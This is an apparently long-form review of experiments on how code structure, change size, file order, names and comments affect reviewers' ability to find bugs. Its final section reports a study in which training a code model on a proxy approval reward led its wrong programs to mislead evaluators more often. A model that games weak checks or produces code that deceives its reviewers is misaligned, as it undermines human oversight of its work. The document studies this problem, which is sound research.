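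The evidence on whether indentation helps readers is inconsistent. Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Indentation in Source Code*, knew of nine earlier publications on the subject, of which three found a benefit, five found none and one was unclear. In their own randomised trial, unindented code took between 142% and 269% longer to read. But slower reading doesn't necessarily lead to mistakes. In the Java replication, students misread only 2 of 33 snippets that had bad indentation but kept their braces.

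### Judging code that contains bugs

None of the experiments described so far asked anyone to find a bug. They measured participants' predictions of the code's output, their reading time or their opinions, as did most of the studies that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed.

Lubo Argumedo reports an experiment that comes closer to code review. (Johnson, Lubo and colleagues published parts of it in a 2019 conference paper.) It tested the common advice to keep nesting shallow and to avoid `do`/`while` loops, which check their condition at the end. The 275 participants were mostly undergraduates, though 61 worked as developers.

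One of the problems was to return the largest of three whole numbers. A flat solution looks something like this:

```java
int largest = a;
if (b > largest) { largest = b; }
if (c > largest) { largest = c; }
return largest;
```

A nested solution compares the numbers in pairs:

```java
int largest;
if (a < b) {
    if (b < c) { largest = c; } else { largest = b; }
} else {
    if (a < c) { largest = c; } else { largest = a; }
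}
return largest;
```

For each of four such problems, participants saw a method that was either flat or nested, and either correct or wrong. They could read the method and a description of the problem for as long as they liked. Then, when they could no longer see the code, they rated its readability, answered a multiple-choice question about its behaviour, rated their confidence and said whether the method was logically correct.

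The thesis reports the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What participants did | Effect of flat code (*d*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rated readability | 1.10 higher | below 0.0001 |
| Read the problem and the code | 0.48 less time | below 0.0001 |
| Rated their own confidence | 0.45 higher | below 0.0001 |
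| Answered a question about behaviour | 0.12 more accurate | 0.0495 |
| Judged whether the method was correct | 0.07 more accurate | 0.26 |

People strongly preferred flat code, read it faster and felt surer that they had understood it, but they were hardly any better at saying whether it was correct, which is the task closest to a reviewer's job. The correctness judgements therefore don't support the suggestion in the thesis's abstract that flat code improves the ability to find bugs.

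These results don't rule out an effect either. For a yes-or-no judgement, a *d* of 0.07 is a difference of at most three or four percentage points. With roughly 550 judgements of each kind of code, the true effect could plausibly range from flat code being slightly worse to it being nearly ten points better.

The averages could also hide a difference in how many bugs people miss. The test combined correct and wrong methods, so it measured overall accuracy and not the false positive rate, which is how often people accept wrong methods. People might, for example, accept 90% of correct flat methods and 40% of wrong ones, but 95% of correct nested methods and 45% of wrong ones. They would be right 75% of the time in both cases, yet miss more bugs in the nested code. Nested code could equally make people more suspicious, so that they miss fewer bugs. Testing this would require separate acceptance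 rates for wrong flat methods and wrong nested methods.

Participants' accuracy depended far more on whether a method was correct than on how it was nested. They judged correct methods much more accurately than wrong ones (*d* = 0.70), because they tended to assume that wrong code was right. They showed a similar bias on the methods written to test `do`/`while` loops. Avoiding those loops had no significant effect on time, confidence or accuracy, although two-thirds of participants preferred the versions without them.

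This experiment is an imperfect model of code review. Participants had to answer from memory, whereas a real reviewer can keep looking at the code. The flat methods were about six lines shorter on average, which Lubo Argumedo thinks probably explains why people read them faster. All the methods were short and self-contained, so even the nested ones may not have been tangled enough to confuse anyone. The researchers also didn't choose the bugs systematically, so a different set might give a different result.

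In the experiment by Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier, by contrast, greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Both results could be right if complexity hides bugs only when there is enough of it, or when the reader is short of time. Lubo Argumedo's participants had no deadline, so they could make up for the nesting by reading for longer. A reviewer with ten more changes waiting may not spend the extra reading time that so many of these experiments found, and could miss bugs as a result.

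## Does the size and arrangement of a change affect what reviewers find?

A change can be hard to review even if every line is plain and familiar, because there are many lines or because two lines that need to be understood together are far apart. Rewriting confusing constructs wouldn't help with either problem. People can hold only a few facts in mind at once, and their attention tends to fade over a long review, so they might miss a bug just because of where it is in the change.

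### Bugs that depend on two places at once

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, examined the defects that people had most trouble finding in an experiment on object-oriented code. Object-oriented programs consist of classes, each of which combines data with the functions that work on it. Many of these defects were "delocalised", meaning that a reader had to combine information from different parts of the software to recognise them. Dunsmore and colleagues argue that object-oriented code is likely to make this problem worse.

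Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, used a bug that shows how this works. It was in a small change that lets the users of a text editor rearrange the columns in its file browser. Slightly shortened, the two lines that matter are:

```java
// In the class that keeps track of the columns
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

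// In the class that displays them
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The definition lists the column's old position and then its new one, but the call passes them in the opposite order. Neither line is wrong by itself, since a function can be defined with its arguments in either order, and Java accepts the call because both arguments are whole numbers. To find the bug, a reviewer has to read the definition, remember the order while reading the rest of the function, and notice that the call reverses it.

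If a column moves from position 2 to position 4, the call reports a move from 4 to 2, and the program moves the wrong column in its own records. A quick test could easily miss this, because moving a column by one place swaps two neighbours, which gives the right result in either direction.

In this small change, the definition and the call were next to each other. In a larger one, hundreds of lines could separate them, or the definition could be in old code that the reviewer never opens.

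Baum and colleagues also tested whether people with more working memory are better at finding such bugs. They measured working memory by asking 45 of their participants to remember letters while doing simple sums. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). For other defects, the correlation was almost zero. We'd expect this if delocalised defects are hard to find because reviewers have to hold distant facts in mind, but the relationship is modest, and people with good working memory may differ in other ways too. Time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor than working memory.

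This kind of bug complicates the usual advice about readable code. Splitting a long function into several short ones gives each a lower cyclomatic complexity, but it can also move related facts further apart. Verbose code may also separate them by putting more lines in between.

### Small and large changes

The main experiment by Baum and colleagues had 50 participants, almost all professional developers. Each reviewed one small change and then two large ones in random order. Each large change affected seven files, which is roughly typical of commercial reviews.

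| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of new code on display | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Review time per line (seconds) | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

(The times per line come from dividing the average review time by the number of lines.)

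The bugs in the large changes might simply have been harder to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared bugs of one type, swapped arguments. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 found the swap in the small change. Change A, a large change, had two swaps, which 19 and 16 reviewers found. Comparing each reviewer's result on the small change with their result on each swap in change A gives 100 pairs. In 43 pairs, the reviewer found only the swap in the small change, and in two pairs, only the swap in change A.

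That's a big gap, and differences in skill can't explain it because the reviewers were the same people. But it doesn't prove that size was the cause. Reviewers always saw the small change first, so they may have been more tired during the later reviews. Tiredness probably wasn't the main problem, though, since they did about equally well on the swaps in change A whether it was their second or third review. The swaps were also in different code, and the small change was simpler as well as shorter.

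We can't learn much about the separate effects of size and complexity by comparing A with B. A had twice as many lines but was less complex, partly because much of it was moved code. Reviewers found the same share of the defects in both, but the defects differed, so the equal shares could be a coincidence.

Even if size caused reviewers to miss bugs, they may have missed them because they couldn't keep track of everything or because they read faster. Reviewers spent about five times as long per line on the small change as on A. We'd expect overload from the large changes to hurt people with less working memory the most, but Baum and colleagues found no significant sign of that. They conclude that they can't tell overload from lower effort. The difference matters because more time would help a hurried reviewer but might not help an overloaded one.

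In this experiment, reviewers missed more bugs in larger, more complex changes, and size quite likely caused some of the misses. A cleaner test would put the same bug in the same few lines and randomly vary the amount of surrounding code.

### Which file comes first

Popular review tools such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically, and reviewers often follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) summarises earlier research in which reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list.

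In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of files in a change affects which bugs people find. They wrote a Java change with five files of similar length (44 to 63 lines) and put one bug in the first file and another in the last. They then randomly assigned 106 participants, most of them software developers, to see the files in this order or with the first and last swapped. The participants didn't know in advance that the change contained planted bugs.

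One bug was in a function that calculates discounts. According to the comment above it, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing `break` in a list of shipping rates. In Java, `break` stops the program from continuing into the next case. Without it, the program charged UK orders the UK rate and then doubled the charge.

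| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues assigned the order at random, so the result for the discount bug is good evidence that position itself causes reviewers to miss bugs. They report the fall from 61% to 36% as 64% lower odds of finding the bug.

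They suggest that file position affected detection of the missing `break` less because that bug takes less thought to find. One participant who found it habitually checked every list of cases for missing `break` statements. To find the discount bug, a reviewer had to read the comment carefully and compare it with the code. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that position affects detection of the two bugs differently. Reviewers found both less often in the last file, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

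On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This difference is consistent with reviewers giving later files less attention, although a file can be on screen without being read. When the researchers revealed the discount bug, 73% of participants said its position hadn't influenced whether they found it, but they had little basis for judging because each had seen the files in only one order.

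Fregnan and colleagues also studied GitHub reviews from 138 Java projects. Files shown later in a review received fewer comments, even after adjusting for how many lines had changed and whether the file contained tests. This is consistent with the experiment, but a comment doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer found a bug.

Like file order, an automated review can steer a reviewer's attention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave professional developers a review written by ChatGPT as a starting point. The developers mostly concentrated on the places it mentioned, and they found no more of the serious problems than they did without it.

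Presenting a change in a better order might help reviewers find defects, but the evidence is weak. Reviewers in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) complained that alphabetical order separates code from its tests, which makes it hard to check whether the tests are adequate. Baum and colleagues compared orders that kept related parts together with orders that scattered them. In the comparison that kept each file in one piece, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour when related parts were together and 5.5 when they were scattered. That comparison included only 18 people, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their other comparisons showed no clear benefit either.

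### Size in real projects

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effects in 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. They couldn't observe missed bugs directly, so they counted a file as having had one if the next pull request to change it appeared to include a bug fix to that file, judging by words such as "fix" or "error" in the description.

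This is a crude measure. It labels 57% of the files in the analysis as buggy, which seems far too high to reflect bugs that reviewers missed. A file that developers are actively working on will often be part of a fix, even if the bug has nothing to do with the previous change.

By this measure, the share of buggy files rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The share did not rise or fall steadily with pull request size. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. That could be true, but small pull requests may also be more common in code that needs frequent fixes. With a measure like this, the pattern is weak evidence for or against the idea that size causes reviewers to miss bugs.

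The results for comments are easier to interpret. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate is constant, going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds. Reviewers therefore seem to give each file less attention in larger changes, although this result doesn't show how many more bugs they miss.

### Splitting a change into pieces

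Splitting a large change might make it easier to review. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* with 28 developers and graduate students. Participants reviewed a change to a small Pac-Man-like game that added a new behaviour for one of the enemies and reorganised existing code. Half reviewed the change as one pull request, and half reviewed it as two. The code contained three planted bugs.

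| | One mixed change | Two separate changes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, in total | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms, in total | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements, in total | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more bugs, and it had no significant effect on how long they took or how well they understood the purpose of the change. The only significant benefit was fewer false alarms. For example, one person reviewing the mixed change complained that only one class used a certain function, when others used it too. But there were only seven false alarms in total, and di Biase and colleagues didn't correct for running several tests, so this result could be a fluke.

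The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect on bugs. Reviewers varied so much that splitting could plausibly have led each one to find anything from about 0.8 fewer bugs to 0.4 more. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, as di Biase and colleagues describe it, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about the same amount of time.

The whole change in di Biase and colleagues' experiment was only about 100 lines, so it may have been too easy to review for splitting to help much. Even the largest change in Baum and colleagues' experiment was under 500 lines. An AI agent that submits several thousand lines at once would give its reviewer a much harder job than these participants had, and splitting might help more in that case.

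How such a change is split would also matter. If one pull request defined `columnMoved` and another called it, each would look correct by itself, and a reviewer who read only the changed lines would never see the definition and the call together.

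## When names and comments are trusted over what the code does

A reviewer who sees only a call to `columnMoved` has to guess from the name what the function does and which position is the first argument. Programmers make guesses like this all the time because nobody can read all of a large program before changing part of it. The guesses are usually right. But when a function has a bug, its name often describes what it should do, so a reviewer who relies on the name will believe the function works.

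### Guessing first and checking later

Ruven Brooks (not Fred Brooks, whose terms for complexity appeared earlier) proposed a theory of this habit in 1983. As Tiemens (1989) explains it in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, readers form a first guess about a program as soon as they learn anything about its purpose, and its name is usually enough. From "this program produces invoices" they derive smaller guesses, for example that it must add up prices somewhere, until they reach one specific enough to check. Then they scan the code for beacons, which are familiar features that suggest what a whole piece of code does. A pair of loops with a comparison and a swap inside suggests sorting. Once readers are satisfied with a guess, they treat the matching lines as explained and move on to the next guess.

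Avidan and Feitelson report in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* that Gellenbeck and Cook found that meaningful procedure and variable names also serve as beacons.

In Brooks's theory, readers fully understand a program when they have matched every guess to some code and every line of code to a guess. If something is left over, they can change the guess or reinterpret the code. Tiemens says people mostly reinterpret the code, because they can rarely think of many other guesses that would fit. Someone who knows a program prints numbers in ascending order will keep believing it sorts them, even if they can't find the sort at first. A reviewer may likewise reinterpret a faulty line to fit their guess and miss the bug.

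Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether beacons matter by letting programmers study a program briefly and then asking them to recall it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others. Novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others, partly because they remembered the start of the program best and the beacons were often deep inside it. Experts sometimes remembered that they had seen a sort but not which kind.

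If experts pay most attention to beacons, they might miss a bug in the surrounding lines. For example, a sorting function still contains the familiar swap even if its loop stops one element too early. But Wiedenbeck measured memory, and people can check a line properly and then forget it.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts rely on two kinds of knowledge. "Programming plans" are standard fragments of code, such as a loop that keeps a running total. "Rules of discourse" are conventions that programmers expect each other to follow, such as giving a variable a name that reflects its function. In Soloway's theory, readers work mainly from the code upwards, recognising plans and combining them into larger goals. They still do some guessing, because a reader who recognises most of a plan may assume that the rest is there. Soloway and Ehrlich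 found that experienced programmers had more trouble with programs that didn't follow the usual plans.

In one of their tasks, people had to fill in a missing comparison. Here is a similar problem in Python:

```python
maximum = 1000000
for number in numbers:
    if number ___ maximum:
        maximum = number
```

The right answer is `<`, and the only clue is the starting value of 1,000,000. With `<`, the code finds the smallest number in the list, as long as the list has one below a million. The name `maximum` suggests `>`, which would normally find the largest number, but then the starting value makes no sense, because `maximum` would stay at 1,000,000 unless the list contained something bigger.

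Feitelson objects that the original task didn't test what happens when a name merely fails to reflect a variable's function, because the name contradicted the code and people had to be especially diligent to notice. That's a fair criticism of an experiment on naming, but the contradiction makes the task more relevant to code review, since many bugs are contradictions of this kind. A reviewer can't tell from the code whether the name or the starting value is wrong. The starting value is a bug if the program should find the largest number, but if it should find the smallest, the code is fine and only the name is bad.

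There are other theories of how people understand programs, and von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) compare six in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*. Programmers also read in different ways. Littman and colleagues found two strategies about equally common. Some programmers systematically traced data and control through the program before changing anything, while others studied only the parts they expected to change. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warned that understanding can go wrong when it depends on purely local clues, and that maintainers typically work under pressure.

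### Do descriptive names help people find bugs?

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find the defect in each of six 15-line functions. Three had a semantic error and three had a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon. In each set of three, one function used ordinary words as names, one used abbreviations, and one used letters in alphabetical order. A comment at the top of every function described what it should do and what the variables were for.

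Developers found semantic errors faster when the names were words. The median improvement was 21% over letters and 13% over abbreviations. The naming style made no significant difference to how fast they found syntax errors, which can be found without understanding the code.

Full-word variable names probably help because they make some mistakes look odd. In an example from Hofmeister and colleagues, a login function compares the password with the user. Most programmers would notice a problem with `password == user`, but `b == a` looks fine. Single-letter names also made developers go back to the comment more often, presumably to look up what the variables meant.

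The experiment measured speed, though, so it doesn't show whether good names lead fewer people to miss a bug. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded 63 of the 135 people who finished, including anyone who still hadn't found a defect after three attempts. The developers also knew that every function contained a defect, so they had no reason to trust the code. Feitelson also points out that some of the abbreviations were misleading. One function used `str` as short for `start`, but programmers usually read `str` as "string", so part of the disadvantage of abbreviations may come from bad choices like that one.

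Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, similarly found that 88 Java developers located a semantic defect about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive. With these names, they also spent more time on the lines before the defect and changed reading direction less often. The effect was clear only among the more experienced developers, which fits Wiedenbeck's results, since a beacon helps only someone who recognises it.

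In contrast, Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, found that using full words instead of abbreviations in names made no overall difference to the effort, effectiveness or efficiency of fixing faults. Their four experiments had 100 participants in total.

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that good abbreviations keep most of the meaning of the full word. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues found that people understood code best with full words, but in many cases the advantage over abbreviations wasn't statistically significant. Experience could also matter. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, describe Scanniello and colleagues' result as one about novices, although that study's 100 participants had varied backgrounds.

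The third explanation is the most interesting for code review. Scanniello and colleagues also studied six professionals in detail and found that they worked more methodically and took in more of the code when names were abbreviated. People may make up for poor names by reading more carefully. If so, good names save effort but don't necessarily help people find more bugs. Six people are too few to establish this.

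*Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) discusses the 19% advantage that Hofmeister and colleagues found for words over the other two styles combined, and concludes that the issue is probably "not worth worrying about". That seems reasonable for reading time, but a reviewer cares more about whether they find the bug at all. The closest evidence on that is Scanniello and colleagues' null result for effectiveness, though their participants, like those in the other experiments, were already looking for a fault.

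### Real names that misled professionals

Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six functions from popular Java libraries, with the function names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others began with single letters and then saw the original names in two stages, one for the parameters (the values that a caller passes in) and one for the local variables.

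| Function | What it does | Minutes needed with original names | Minutes needed starting with letters | Failures with original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | None |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first match for any of several strings | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | None |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between pairs of markers | 6–15 | 15–18 | None |
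| `repeat` | Repeats a string | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | None |
| `replaceChars` | Replaces several characters at once | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | 2 of 4 wrong |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a string by replacing its middle | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups | 1 wrong, 1 gave up |

The original names made a statistically significant difference to the time developers needed for the first three functions. For the last two, some developers who had the original names got the answer wrong or gave up, while everyone who started with letters in place of the names got it right.

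`replaceChars` has parameters called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Given the text "cat", the search characters "ct" and the replacements "bd", it changes each "c" to "b" and each "t" to "d", which makes "bad". Three of the four developers who saw the original names thought at first that the function searched for one string and replaced it with another, which would leave "cat" unchanged because it doesn't contain "ct". They felt that the parameters made the purpose clear and that they only needed to verify it. One changed his mind after looking at the code further, but the other two kept their first idea after looking at code that contradicted it, as we'd expect from Brooks's theory.

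In `abbreviateMiddle`, one problem was a variable called `targetSting`, a misspelling of `targetString`. It holds a number, which the function uses to work out how much of the original text to keep. Developers also couldn't tell what the parameter `length` was the length of.

Feitelson later described these names as worse than meaningless ones. That goes a bit too far, because the developers who started with letters saw some or all of the original names before the end. With `replaceChars`, the first set of names they saw was always enough for them to reach the right answer. So the experiment compared people who saw the names first with people who saw them after trying to work out the code, and the names may have misled only those who hadn't yet studied the body. The numbers are also tiny, and Avidan and Feitelson suggest that non-native English speakers may treat "chars" and "string" as synonyms.

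Still, Avidan and Feitelson hadn't chosen these functions for their bad names, and didn't realise how bad some of them were until the experiment was under way. Bad names are probably quite common, because an author can't easily tell how other people will read a name. When Feitelson and colleagues asked people to name things in various programming scenarios, the median probability that two of them would choose the same name was only 6.9%. Most people usually understood a name that someone else had chosen, but a minority didn't.

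The code for `reverse` subtracts 1 from the end position because the range stops just before it. Everyone who first saw the version with letters for names missed the significance of this until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. One of them had noticed the `- 1` but misunderstood it. Off-by-one bugs are common, and here an accurate name drew attention to the exact spot where one could occur.

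`repeat` uses a library function to copy parts of an array. Everyone who started with letters instead of the original names read its documentation. Nobody who had the original names did, and they seemed to pay little attention to the call. They were right about what `repeat` does, so skipping the details saved them time. But if the call had copied the wrong part of the array, they might well have missed it.

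Other researchers have studied names that contradict the code more obviously, such as a function whose name starts with `set` but which returns a value. Arnaoudova and colleagues call these "linguistic antipatterns". Fakhoury and colleagues combined eye tracking with brain imaging while programmers tried to locate bugs and, according to Feitelson and colleagues, found that these antipatterns were associated with higher mental effort. That doesn't mean the programmers found fewer bugs. Some of the extra effort may have come from noticing the contradiction and trying to resolve it, as a reviewer should. `replaceChars` caused a different problem, because it seemed easy to the people who misunderstood it.

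### Comments

Comments can mislead readers just as names can, and a comment can state a whole rule that a name can only hint at. Feitelson notes that header comments and method names are meant to tell people what a function does without their having to read its code. This is useful for calling the function but a problem when the reader is supposed to check it.

Helpful comments give reviewers something to compare the code with, but reviewers don't always make the comparison. In the file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, a correct comment next to the faulty line was almost the only sign that the discount code was wrong, and many reviewers missed the bug even when its file came first.

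We don't know how many people would have missed the bug if the comment had also been wrong. A comment that described the faulty rule would have matched the code, so even carefully comparing the two would not have revealed the bug. The best test would be to give people the same faulty function with a correct comment, a wrong comment or no comment, and count how many approve each version. Neither experiment made this comparison, because Hofmeister and colleagues kept an accurate comment above every function, and Avidan and Feitelson removed all comments.

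Experienced developers may already be wary of comments. Feitelson and colleagues cite a study by Salviulo and Scanniello in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names, possibly because programmers often change code and forget to update the comments. Outdated comments are less of a concern when a model has just written both the code and the comments. But a new comment can still be wrong if it accurately describes the model's misinterpretation of the request.

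### One function and two readers

Suppose a website should lock an account when the last three login attempts have all failed. This function receives the attempts in order, with the oldest first:

```python
def should_lock_account(attempts):
    """Return True if the last three login attempts all failed."""
    recent_failures = 0
    for attempt in attempts:
        if not attempt.succeeded:
            recent_failures += 1
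    return recent_failures >= 3
```

A reader who works from cues takes the function's purpose from its name and comment, and expects it to count recent failures and compare the count with three. They find a variable called `recent_failures`, a loop that adds one for each failure, and `>= 3` at the end. They see everything they expected and can explain every line, so they conclude that the function is correct. If they try three failures and then three successes, it returns `True` and then `False`, as it should.

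A line-by-line reader might instead trace what happens when someone fails twice, succeeds, and then fails again:

| Attempt | Result | `recent_failures` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 1 |
| 2 | Failed | 2 |
| 3 | Succeeded | 2 |
| 4 | Failed | 3 |

The function returns `True`, although one of the last three attempts succeeded. The loop counts every failure in the list, however old, because a success never resets the count. If the list goes back far enough, a customer who mistypes their password once a year will lose access in the third year. The function needs an `else` branch that sets `recent_failures` back to 0.

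As with `chk`, tracing the code isn't enough by itself. If the variable were called `n` and the function `f`, with no comment, a careful reader would find a rule that locks accounts after three failures in total, which would be sensible for some websites.

Renaming `recent_failures` to `total_failures` makes the bug much easier to see without fixing it. The last line becomes `return total_failures >= 3`, which contradicts the comment a few lines above about the last three attempts, and a reader can notice this without tracing the loop. But if someone also changes the comment to match the code, the contradiction disappears.

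| Name of the variable | What the comment describes | What a reader must do to find the bug |
|---|---|---|
| `recent_failures` | The last three attempts | Trace the loop and compare it with the comment |
| `total_failures` | The last three attempts | Compare the name with the comment |
| `n` | Nothing (no comment) | Trace the loop and know the requirement |
| `total_failures` | Three failures in total | Know the requirement |

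When code has a bug, a name or comment can't accurately describe both what the code does and what it should do, so its accuracy depends on which of the two it is meant to describe. Names that describe what the code does make the logic easier to follow, and a comment about what it should do gives the reader a standard to check it against. Buggy code is easiest to review when it has both. Reviewers are worst off when all the names and comments describe the intended behaviour and the reviewers mistake it for the actual behaviour.

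### Readable code written by AI

All the experiments on names described here used human-written code, so applying their results to AI-written code takes some guesswork. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a change may also be less alert than the developers in these studies, especially if the tests pass.

A model that writes a function from a request will probably take the name and comment from the request too. If it then gets the logic wrong, the result will look like the first version of `should_lock_account`, with the right rule written above code that doesn't follow it. This could happen even if the model was never trained on human approval. The comment would at least give the reviewer a copy of the requirement to check the code against.

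Whether readable code helps overall depends on the share of reviewers who trace the logic and the share of those reviewers who find the bug. If nobody finds the bug without tracing, multiplying the two gives the share of all reviewers who find it. Descriptive names and comments might help more of those who trace the logic find the bug, by making the logic easier to follow and the requirement easier to remember. But they might also lead fewer reviewers to trace the logic, by making the code look as though it doesn't need checking.

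Suppose 80% of reviewers trace a function with meaningless names and half of those find the bug, so 40% of all reviewers find it. With descriptive names, perhaps 70% of those who trace the function find the bug. The overall share then rises to 42% if 60% of reviewers still trace the function, but falls to 35% if only 50% do. These figures are invented, but they show how better names could help the reviewers who trace the code and still lead to more missed bugs.

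The distinction also explains why the experiments don't settle the argument over whether to blame convoluted code or plausible code. Hofmeister et al. and Schankin et al. told people to look for a defect, which probably pushed *t* close to 1, so their results mostly show what happens once someone is trying to find a bug. Spinellis and Agarwal et al. worry mainly that reviewers won't try hard enough. An experiment could test both by hiding bugs in some functions without warning reviewers, varying only the names and comments, and recording how often reviewers approve the buggy and correct functions.

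In the meantime, the best-supported change is to avoid names that misdescribe the code. Making all names less descriptive would be a mistake, because it would remove the help people got from names like `endIndexExclusive` and might not make them more careful.

Changing the order in which reviewers see information might also help. In Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, the developers who started with letters in place of names had to study the body before they knew what the function was supposed to do, and none of them ended up with a wrong answer. A review tool could similarly hide an important function's names and comments, have the reviewer describe what the code does, and then show the requirement. This would be slow, since those developers often took two or three times as long even with the names revealed in stages, so it would only make sense for code where a mistake would be serious.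 A language model could write the description instead, if it also worked without the names and comments, since these might sway a model too.

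## Does training on human approval make wrong code harder to read?

The experiments described so far measured how well people coped with finished code. Wen and colleagues instead changed the model that writes the code. After they trained it on a stand-in for human approval, people missed more of its mistakes, and its wrong programs became more tangled. The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that training on approval teaches models to hide bugs in tangled code.

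### A reward for passing two easy tests

The problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The team first trained DeepSeek-Coder, a code model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the reference solutions. They then compared this initial model with a version that had further training.

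RLHF usually trains a model to imitate human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings of programs to do this, so they based their substitute for human ratings on the easy tests that evaluators had relied on in the pilot study. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most attempts by the initial model passed. Training on 2,165 problems then made the model more likely to write programs that earned the reward.

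This reward agreed with human verdicts quite well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and only 0.49 between human verdicts and actual correctness. But no person read the programs during training, nor did a model trained to imitate human readers.

To measure the effect, the team chose 250 problems and had people judge a program from each model. They hired 20 evaluators, dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round, and kept ten, all students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

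### Evaluators approved more wrong programs

| | Initial model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | | 14.3 points higher |
| Correctness | | Barely higher |
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

A higher false positive rate could just mean that the evaluators had become more lenient about all code. The figures suggest otherwise. In the earlier notation, where *w* is the share of programs that are wrong and evaluators accept a share *f* of the wrong ones and *a* of the correct ones,

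approvals = *wf* + (1 − *w*)*a*

wrong verdicts = *wf* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)

The approval rate minus the rate of wrong verdicts equals (1 − *w*)(2*a* − 1), where *w* is the share of programs that are wrong and *a* is the share of correct programs that evaluators accept. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so this difference hardly changed. Since *w* hardly changed either, *a* must have stayed about the same. Evaluators accepted correct programs about as often as before but accepted many more wrong ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

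Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two error rates, gave *p* = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A cruder test that counts only how many people did worse would give about 0.02. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but ten people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

The false positive rates have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues calculated them only on problems that both models got wrong, and their sampling method implies that there were about 100 of these. The margin of error on the 18-point rise would then be roughly 13 points either way, before allowing for differences between evaluators.

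Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. But they used nearly all of their ten minutes for both models, so they might have caught more mistakes with more time.

Participants gave each verdict as a level of confidence, and anything above 50% counted as approval. When the trained model misled them, they were mostly 75% confident, not certain. The study's payment scheme makes these levels hard to interpret. Someone who said 75% and was wrong earned $2, the same as someone who answered "unsure", so participants never had a financial reason to answer "unsure".

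### How tangled code could have misled them

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small functions that the main program calls) and higher cyclomatic complexity. Wen and colleagues suggest that evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

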